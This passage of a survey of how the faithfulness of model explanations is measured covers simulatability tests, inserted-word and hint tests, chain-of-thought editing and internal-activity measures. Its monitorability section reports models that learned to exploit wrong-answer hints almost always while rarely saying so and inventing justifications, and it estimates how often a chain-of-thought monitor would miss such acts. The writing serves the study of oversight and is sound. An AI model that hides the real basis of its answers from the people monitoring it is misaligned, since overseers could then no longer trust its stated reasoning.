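Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the observer's correct predictions rise from 60 to 87, a gain of 30 percentage points. On the other 10, they fall from 6 to 5, a loss of 10 points. The ordinary gain over all 100 is 26 points, but the LAS is 10.

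Adjusting for leakage changed the results considerably. On e-SNLI, T5 could predict 93.7 percent of one model's outputs from its explanations, but those explanations had a LAS score of −15.8, mainly because the ones that didn't leak the output misled T5. Human explanations scored 4.3 on e-SNLI and 14.7 on the common-sense questions. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations correlated more strongly with leakage than with LAS.

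But LAS gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, however small either group is. If 97 percent of the explanations leak, the other 3 percent determine half the score. If all of them leak, the score is undefined. Sia and colleagues found that explanations generated from the label alone scored higher on LAS (0.068) than explanations generated from the label and the full input (0.047), whereas a test of faithfulness should rank them the other way round.

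Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, instead withheld the explanations at test time. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model on examples of the teacher's outputs, with or without highlighted words as explanations, and then had it predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs. An explanation that only encodes the label helps the student little in this test. To check this, the researchers marked the first tenth of the words in every positive review and the second tenth in every negative one. With 1,000 training examples, a BERT student trained with these marks agreed with the teacher on 82.8 percent of new film reviews, compared with 91.5 percent for a student trained without any marks.

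Attention helped this student most, raising agreement to 93.9 percent, followed by integrated gradients at 92.6 percent. LIME gave no benefit, at 91.3 percent, although it had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the same teacher. Pruthi and colleagues noticed that attention and integrated gradients highlighted phrases that convey the reviewer's opinion, which suggests another reason why these two methods helped. Because the teacher was right 93.5 percent of the time, highlights that help a student recognise opinions will also help it agree with the teacher, even if the teacher relied on other words. When 30 people took the student's role, those who had seen randomly chosen highlights did best, with 75 percent accuracy, though the differences were not statistically significant.

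### Predicting answers to related questions

Another way to limit leakage is to ask about a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) did this with explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will infer that the model would also answer that penguins can fly. The paper's main measure, precision, is the share of such inferences that match the model's actual answers. A second measure, generality, is higher when an explanation leads to predictions about more varied questions.

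GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. It then answered that it was not hard to find pork belly there, although its explanation implies that it would be. Precision, the share of people's predictions from an explanation that match the model's actual answers, ranged from 77 to 84 percent on yes/no questions that require several facts, and from 85 to 93 percent on choosing the better of two replies. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written afterwards. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01).

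Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the answers without an explanation, so these percentages do not show how much the explanations helped. People can also predict wrongly because their background knowledge differs from the model's. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will expect it to say that pigs can. But a model that does not treat pigs as omnivores could say no without contradicting its explanation.

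*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) redefines precision for longer outputs. The observer infers a range of possible outputs, and the prediction counts as correct if the actual output falls within that range.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing baseline of predictions made without explanations. 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to related questions with 63.4 percent accuracy when they saw its explanations and 61.4 percent when they did not, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Of two language models acting as observers, the weaker gained about 30 points in accuracy and the stronger about 15. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. The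 people gained nothing overall on questions written by language models, but gained 2 to 6 points on questions the researchers created through controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some".

### The February 2026 study

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a much larger test, with 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The researchers wanted a measure that would remain useful as models improve. Tests that look for influences a model's explanation doesn't mention stop working when those influences no longer affect the model.

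The study turned records from seven datasets into yes/no or two-option questions. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, asks whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. For the first six, the second question in each pair came from another real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models then predicted each tested model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. Four of the five were also among the 18 models tested.

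The study divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised average accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 percent. This was 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a normalised gain of 34.7 percent. Accuracy rose for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0 to 36.5 percent after normalisation. Larger models were not consistently better, since the smallest Qwen model had the lowest score but Gemma 3 4B, another small model, had the highest.

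A plausible explanation of an answer might help an observer predict a model's behaviour even if a different model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three leading models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
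| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from those of other models, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted these answers correctly from each model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

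The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The difference suggests that the explanations contain information specific to each model. But a model could also explain itself better than others can because its answers and explanations draw on the same beliefs about, say, why employees leave. It would not need access to how it reached a particular answer. In the table, other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

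Much of that shared benefit may come from correcting the observers' bias toward expecting a change. When a model's answer stayed the same, the observers wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without the explanation, and in 12 to 20 percent with it. Any good argument for the first answer might make an observer less likely to expect a change. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 to 12 for the others, because they already predicted well without explanations.

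For the ten models in the study's breakdown, in 6 to 15 percent of cases all five observers made the wrong prediction despite having the explanation. The study calls these explanations "highly misleading", although some observers may have been wrong without them too. In one Moral Machines question, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

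The average normalised gain was 6.0 percent on Moral Machines, compared with 42.8 percent on the diabetes data. Some models had negative scores on Moral Machines, including −30.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Across the study, inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall. An observer who always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would score 77.8 percent, while the actual score was 35.6 percent. The researchers leave open whether their results would hold for a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning.

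### From prediction to faithfulness

Chen and colleagues describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer must be a person. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, but treats a normalised gain of 1 as perfect faithfulness. This assumes the converse, that an explanation which helps an observer predict the model's behaviour is faithful. The example of the two sorting algorithms shows that the converse is false, because the explanation "it puts the numbers in ascending order" predicts every output of both. Hong and Roth are more careful, and state that explanations can improve predictions without faithfully describing the model's internal process.

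People may be unable to use even a faithful explanation, such as a full list of the model's weights, to predict what the model will do. Other models can have the same difficulty. In the 2026 study, Qwen models' chains of thought were less useful to observers than the explanations in their final responses, perhaps because the chains were more than five times as long. The lower score does not show that the chains were less faithful.

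A gain is better evidence of faithfulness when the new inputs separate the stated reason from other reasons that usually accompany it, for example by moving the actor's name from one film review to another. Most of the pairs in the 2026 study do this fairly well because they differ in only one or two features. The gains are reasonable evidence that the explanations often identify features the models respond to, but they provide much less evidence about how the models combine those features to reach an answer.

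## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A language model generates an explanation of its own answer as it generates any other text, one token at a time. Nothing in that process checks the explanation against the computation that led to the answer, and training the model on human-written explanations doesn't add such a check. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that one label can have several equally valid justifications, and that the model may have relied on something else, such as a spurious correlation.

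### Why the order does not guarantee faithfulness

Lyu and colleagues distinguish between models that predict first, explain first, or do both together. None of these orders guarantees a faithful explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes the faithfulness of an explanation that follows the prediction as "not structurally guaranteed".

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tries to make faithful explanations more likely by having a second network assign the label from the first network's explanation alone. But the explanation may still omit what led the first network to write it, just as the selector in the earlier example reacted to "Iran" but passed on only "disappointed".

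A model that writes its reasoning and its answer in one output can still use the original question when it answers, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) groups chain of thought with explanations written after the answer, and keeps a separate category for systems that predict from the explanation alone.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish *explanatory faithfulness* from *causal faithfulness*. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the model writes the reasoning first. In the "Iran" example, the label depends on the selected word, but that word doesn't reflect how the system reached the label.

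### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, test whether explanations are faithful by adding words to the input. If the added words change the model's answer but the new explanation doesn't mention them, they count the explanation as unfaithful. In one example, the model compares the sentence "A tall person in a suit" with a description of a musician in a black suit. It answers "neutral", meaning that the description neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. When the researchers change the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer becomes "contradiction", but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue".

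They trained T5 models to answer and explain in four arrangements. To find words that changed the answer, they tried random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words suggested by another model trained for the purpose. The ranges in the table cover the four arrangements.

| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the explanation omitted it | Failures among all examples |
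|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE: which of two sentences violates common sense | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

Having one network write the explanation and another then predict the answer did not help. With this setup, 59.0 percent of all CoS-E examples failed, compared with 51.1 percent for a single network that did both. On the other two datasets, the difference was at most one percentage point.

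These rates depend on how many insertions the researchers try, because one failure is enough to count against an example, so they don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. The inserted word may also make the model rely on a different part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues reply that the explanation should still mention the word, since adding it changed the answer. This is reasonable, but the model sees only the altered sentence and isn't asked to compare it with the original. An explanation that names another real cause of the answer would be incomplete but not false.

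Their second test builds a new input from the explanation. One model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat," it answered that the second follows from the first. The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the original answer. On ComVE, 23 to 40 percent of explanations failed this test. On e-SNLI, only 8 to 10 percent did, but the researchers could construct a new input for fewer than half of the examples.

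### Mentions and the size of the effect

Siegel and colleagues found two weaknesses in the inserted-word test. A model that repeats its whole input as its explanation always passes, because the explanation always includes the inserted word. The test also does not detect any effect that leaves the top answer unchanged, so it can count a shift in probability from 49 to 51 percent but not one from 1 to 49 percent.

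Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures each insertion's effect by the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each answer $y$ before and after the insertion. If "supposedly" before "great" lowers a film review's probability of being positive from 0.98 to 0.60, the probability of negative rises from 0.02 to 0.40 and the distance is 0.38. The CCT score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the input no longer helps, because a model has to mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

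The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B, the largest of the three models they tested. ECQA is a set of common-sense questions.

| Dataset | Omitted words that changed the answer: answer first | Explanation first | CCT score: answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 37.2% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 28.8% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

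ECQA had the fewest omissions but also the lowest correlations, because its explanations tended to be long and repeat much of the question. Neither order was better on every dataset. CCT still checks only whether a word appears, so an illogical explanation with the right pattern of mentions would score well.

### Hints to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used biasing hints instead of neutral words. Some prompts suggested an answer, and others contained worked examples in which the right answer was always A. A chain of thought counted as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the text did not mention it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that nobody should expect a model to mention a feature it doesn't recognise. An explanation that leaves out what changed the answer is incomplete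 whether or not the model could have reported it, so their objection matters for judging the model's honesty but not the explanation's completeness.

In April 2025, Anthropic published a similar experiment on two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a certain option, fake metadata that contained the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Unfaithful chains were substantially longer than faithful ones on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

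Both models are now old. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model, Anthropic wrote that the model used such hints much less than its predecessors did, and in some settings hardly at all. In later system cards, Anthropic stated that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning, because its best tests relied on misbehaviour that recent models rarely showed.

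The cards overstated the change. Newer Claude models still follow hints, although they follow wrong hints less often than correct ones. When they follow a wrong hint, their reasoning is more likely to mention it. The measured rates also depend heavily on which model judges whether a chain of thought mentions the hint, and R1's published figures have been hard to reproduce. Outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning for many recent models, so they cannot test the full text.

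### Editing the reasoning

Causal faithfulness requires a different kind of test, in which researchers change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) devised four such tests, which Parcalabescu and Frank describe:

- *Early answering* cuts the reasoning short.
- *Adding mistakes* inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning and lets the model continue.
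- *Filler tokens* replace the reasoning with dots.

If a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, the answer should often change in every test except paraphrasing, which preserves the meaning. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of a model that calculates 3! as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If someone changes the result in the reasoning to 8 and the model still answers 6, the written calculation did not determine the answer. The original calculation may still accurately describe what the model computed internally.

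Parcalabescu and Frank also object that chain of thought improved accuracy only slightly in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. A model that can answer from the question alone hardly needs its written reasoning, so these tests are more informative on problems the model cannot solve without that reasoning.

Deleting a reasoning step from the text leaves the knowledge in the model, which may work out the step again. Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore make the model unlearn the knowledge in its reasoning steps. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method as treating an explanation as more faithful the more the model's prediction changes after unlearning. Suppose a model reasons that Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona* and that the director was therefore Swedish. If it still answers "Sweden" after unlearning the fact about Bergman, it probably has another way to reach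 the answer. A changed answer is harder to interpret, since unlearning one fact may damage related knowledge.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests that edit inputs or reasoning measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because these tests only compare a model's outputs with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A network could produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes that happen to agree, and a deceptive model could keep its outputs consistent.

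They ran the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples for each combination. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI examples that were faithful according to each test, for three of the models.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Biasing hints | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 |
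| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers edited the hints or the reasoning, so it passed every example in the tests where a stable answer counts as faithful and failed every example in those where a changed answer does. The chat version of Llama 2 looks more faithful on two tests and less faithful on four. We should expect some disagreement between tests, because omitting a cause and ignoring one's written reasoning are different faults, but it means the percentages can't be combined into a single rate of faithfulness.

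Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which input tokens contribute to the answer with which contribute to the explanation. It computes a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each input token $j$ and rescales it to

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

For an explanation, it averages these ratios over all the tokens that the model writes. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose "great", "love" and an actor's name contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to a positive label, but 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation. The score is then about 0.32, because the label depends mostly on the actor's name and the explanation depends mostly on "great" and "love".

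CC-SHAP works without specially edited inputs and varies little between runs, but takes about four minutes per example. Chat models tended to score higher than their base versions, and Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear relation with model size. They describe CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's inner workings.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, defend tests that change the input. They cannot directly observe the computation behind a decision, so they use the observable influence of an inserted word as a proxy. This defence is stronger when an explanation fails the test than when it passes. If a word changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause, whatever happened inside the network, but an explanation that does mention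 the word may still be wrong about how it affected the answer.

### Comparing explanations with internal activity

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) object to CC-SHAP because computing Shapley values requires many inputs with missing words, which are unlike anything in the training data. Their alternative, Causal Faithfulness (CaF), uses activation patching to examine the model's internals. They replace a few words so that the model's answer changes, then restore the original activations one layer and token position at a time. This produces a grid of effects on the answer and another on the explanation, and CaF is the cosine similarity between the two grids.

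To support the change of method, they checked whether each method gives the most importance to the words they had replaced. Activation patching did so in nearly 95 percent of cases, and SHAP was far less consistent. But this comparison favours patching, because the original and altered inputs differ only in those words. Restoring the activations at those words in an early layer therefore almost restores the original input.

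Yeo and colleagues tested base and chat versions of three Gemma 2 models on 100 examples from each of three datasets. On ComVE, the chat versions had CaF scores of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.51, compared with −0.06, 0.24 and 0.39 for the base versions. The two measures of agreement, CaF and CC-SHAP, can give different results. On CoS-E, the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter chat models had almost equal CaF scores (0.39 and 0.37), but their CC-SHAP scores were 0.89 and 0.15.

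Bhan and colleagues point out that neither measure accounts for what the network's representations mean. The measures also don't account for what the explanation states. The explanations "positive because of 'great'" and "positive despite 'great'" make opposite claims, but they might depend on the same words and activations.

NeuroFaith checks whether the concepts cited in an explanation also appear inside the network that wrote it. A language model first extracts the concepts from the explanation. For a question such as "What country is the director of *Persona* from?", the concept is the intermediate answer, Ingmar Bergman. A method called Patchscopes then turns the network's activations into text, and the explanation counts as faithful if the name appears in at least one of these texts.

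When Gemma 2 answered correctly, 48 percent of the smallest model's explanations and 69 percent of the largest model's were faithful by this measure. Patchscopes found the correct intermediate fact in only 48 to 65 percent of these cases. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut. Patchscopes may also miss facts that are present and, as with probes, a fact it finds may play no part in the answer.

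For classification, NeuroFaith tests whether the model uses the concepts cited in its explanation, as well as whether they are present in its activations. It removes the direction that represents a concept from the activations and measures whether the probability of the chosen label falls. On news articles that the models classified correctly, the probability fell for 55 percent of cited concepts in the smallest Gemma 2 model, 96 percent in the middle one and 74 percent in the largest. This is stronger evidence than presence alone, but the score covers only the concepts that the explanation mentions, so an explanation that names one minor factor and omits the decisive one gets a perfect score. The inserted-word test has the opposite bias because it penalises only omissions.

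*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to classify single chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Its detector, CIE-Scorer, selects the most informative tokens in each sentence and traces how internal features contribute to them. It combines the results into a graph of the whole chain and measures how much this differs from a second graph that represents the written sentences. It treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness. On four datasets, the detector classified 69 to 78 percent of chains correctly, compared with 53 to 74 percent for a language model that judged the text alone.

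However, the correct labels came from people who looked for signs such as reasoning written to justify a predetermined answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's second guideline excludes such human judgements. Shen and colleagues also trained the detector to produce large differences for chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Its accuracy therefore shows that internal activity helps predict human labels, but not that the difference between the graphs measures faithfulness.

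### Should faithfulness be the standard?

*From Plausible to Actionable* questions whether researchers should judge self-explanations mainly by their faithfulness. It argues that a model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. It also argues that all three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg identified fail for language models. Besides the variation between runs mentioned earlier, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may keep predicting a sentiment after all the words that express it are removed.

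These problems make testing harder but not impossible. Siegel and colleagues dealt with random variation by always taking the model's most probable next token. If removing the words that an explanation cites doesn't change the model's sentiment label, the test may have worked as intended, and *From Plausible to Actionable* itself accepts that this result can be evidence of unfaithfulness.

The paper proposes that researchers also assess how well self-explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them. A medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence whether or not it influenced the model. But someone investigating why an automated system refused a loan needs to know what actually led to the refusal. The paper acknowledges this limit and states that people cannot safely act on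 an unfaithful explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defends the usual standard by arguing that a self-explanation, like LIME's simple model, can show how the original model behaves on similar inputs. The gains in prediction described earlier support this comparison, even if the model has no access to its own computation.

### Monitorability

People who oversee an AI system may not need a complete account of its reasoning if they can tell when it is misbehaving. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning text. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful, for example if it includes the model's plan to cheat but omits half of its other reasons. A faithful chain of thought may also be useless to a monitor if it is too long or obscure to follow.

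Anthropic trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for choosing those answers. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. Instead, they often invented arguments for the wrong answer.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post about these experiments, concludes that monitoring is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least where the model doesn't need to reason in writing, but that it might still help people notice undesired behaviour. Repeated misbehaviour is much easier to catch. If each act has a 25 percent chance of appearing in the reasoning, independently of the others, a monitor that reads everything has a 94 percent chance of catching at least one of ten acts, but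 only a 25 percent chance of catching an act that happens once. If the chance per act is 2 percent, the monitor has only an 18 percent chance of catching at least one of ten.

A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* warned against taking the results as strong evidence against monitoring a model's chain of thought. Following an obvious hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down, but a complicated plan might require written steps that a monitor could read. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to make the chain of thought necessary, so the experiments do not settle whether a complicated plan would require written steps.

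### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Anthropic also tested whether models become more faithful when reasoning is more useful to them. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, with rewards for correct answers. The share of hints that the model mentioned in its reasoning rose at first, by a relative 63 percent on one set of questions and 41 percent on another. It then levelled off at 28 and 20 percent, respectively, despite much more training.

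Cheah and colleagues reward faithful explanations directly. In one of their examples, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted, the model might instead answer that Jordan wanted to take credit for the work, and its explanation should then mention "secretly". The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions an inserted word that changed its answer, or leaves out one that did not. The two cases are equally common in the training data, so a model that always mentions the inserted word, or never does, earns only half of the possible reward.

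Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters and measured the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen 3 on new examples from the same datasets, and the models didn't achieve this by copying more of the input. They also trained separate versions to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a word had changed their answer. These versions did this fairly well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55, but still failed to mention the words in their explanations, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

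The improvement transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints about what a user or teacher believed, and Qwen showed no similar gain. Training on hints did not help either model with random words. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which may leave out context that a reader needs.

The reward relied on records of which words changed the models' answers. Cheah and colleagues made these records before training and did not update them as the models changed. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the models' answers moving closer to the old records rather than from better disclosure.

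Bhan and colleagues tried to make explanations more faithful without retraining the model. They found a direction in the activations that separates faithful from unfaithful explanations, as NeuroFaith scores them, and added it while the model was writing. This made 9 to 11 percent of the unfaithful explanations faithful by the same measure. Suppressing a direction that other researchers had linked to hallucination worked almost as well.

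## How the tests of faithfulness are themselves tested

Bhan and colleagues judged their method by the same measure they had used to design it, so the improvement means little unless that measure detects faithfulness. Researchers call the testing of such measures meta-evaluation. Some studies check whether a measure gives consistent results, and others check whether it scores faithful explanations higher than unfaithful ones.

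### Consistency

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their approach from psychological testing. A test is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They could not check validity without knowing the correct explanations, so they checked reliability instead, since an unreliable test cannot be valid.

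In one study, researchers used a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86 percent accuracy. They explained its outputs on 10,000 test images with four attribution methods, including gradient times input and SHAP, and added an edge detector, which ignores the network. They scored the heatmaps with three measures. Two were versions of AOPC, one deleting the most important pixels first and the other the least important. The third was the correlation between each pixel's importance and the effect of changing that pixel alone.

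A reliable measure should rank the methods in a similar order on most images. Tomsett and colleagues quantified this with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which that measure consistently ranked low, it was 0.37.

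Small choices in the test also changed the results. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector did best. It gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over those areas removes little that the network needs. For the most important pixels, the pixel-by-pixel measure correlated weakly at best with AOPC (0.00 to 0.34).

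Tomsett and colleagues studied one small image network and presented the results only as an illustration of what can go wrong. A low alpha may partly reflect real differences in faithfulness, since a method could be more faithful for pictures of frogs than for pictures of ships. But such differences would not justify giving the best score to a heatmap that contains no information about the network.

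### Real and random explanations

Measures for text also contradict each other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four explanations of a classifier's label for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked leave-one-out first and LIME last. Another measure, the share of top-ranked words one must delete to change the label, ranked LIME first and leave-one-out last.

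To decide which measures to trust, they defined a measure's diagnosticity as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that measure $F$ scores explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. For each dataset and model they built 8,000 pairs. One explanation in each pair came from LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients, and the other gave every word a random score. The table shows average diagnosticity over three datasets, in percent, for BERT and for a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

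| Measure | BERT | CNN | Average runs of the model per film review (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Correlation of importance with the model's score as words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 | 193 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of deleting each word | 66.9 | 71.0 | 193 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 79 |
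| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

The last measure scores far below 50 percent because deleting one word rarely changes the label. When the label stays the same, both explanations get the same score, which counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do well and need few runs. Even these did not give the real explanation the better score in about a quarter of the pairs, although a random explanation should be easy to beat.

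The design is also circular, because calculating diagnosticity requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, which is what the measures under test are meant to establish. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this "paradox". They require only that the real explanation be more faithful than the random one with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, and prove that the resulting error is less than $\varepsilon$. They argue that $\varepsilon$ must be small because real methods use the model and random scores do not, but they do not measure $\varepsilon$.

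The share of pairs in which the random explanation is more faithful may not be small, since several popular methods did no better than random rankings in Hooker and colleagues' study of images. If the random explanation were more faithful in 30 of 100 pairs, a perfect measure would score 70 percent, while a measure that always favoured the real method would score 100 percent. LIME, leave-one-out and all six measures remove words, so some of the agreement between the methods and the measures may come from this shared procedure.

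Diagnosticity also varies with the details of the experiment. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), which used a partly different set of tasks, normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency had diagnosticity scores of only 0.394 and 0.349. "Soft" versions, which account for the size of the importance scores, reached 0.529 and 0.462, but which attribution methods came out best still depended on the measure.

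### Edited models

A test of faithfulness measures for written explanations needs unfaithful explanations that are still believable, because random words would not make a sensible explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce them by editing facts in the model. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

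They did this for four tasks and tested seven measures on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the main experiments they made the edits through the prompt and used prepared explanations that stated the edited facts. The table gives the share of pairs in which each measure scored the faithful explanation higher, with Qwen's result first. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works both for explanations written after the answer and for chains of thought.

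| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Inserted words | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
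| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
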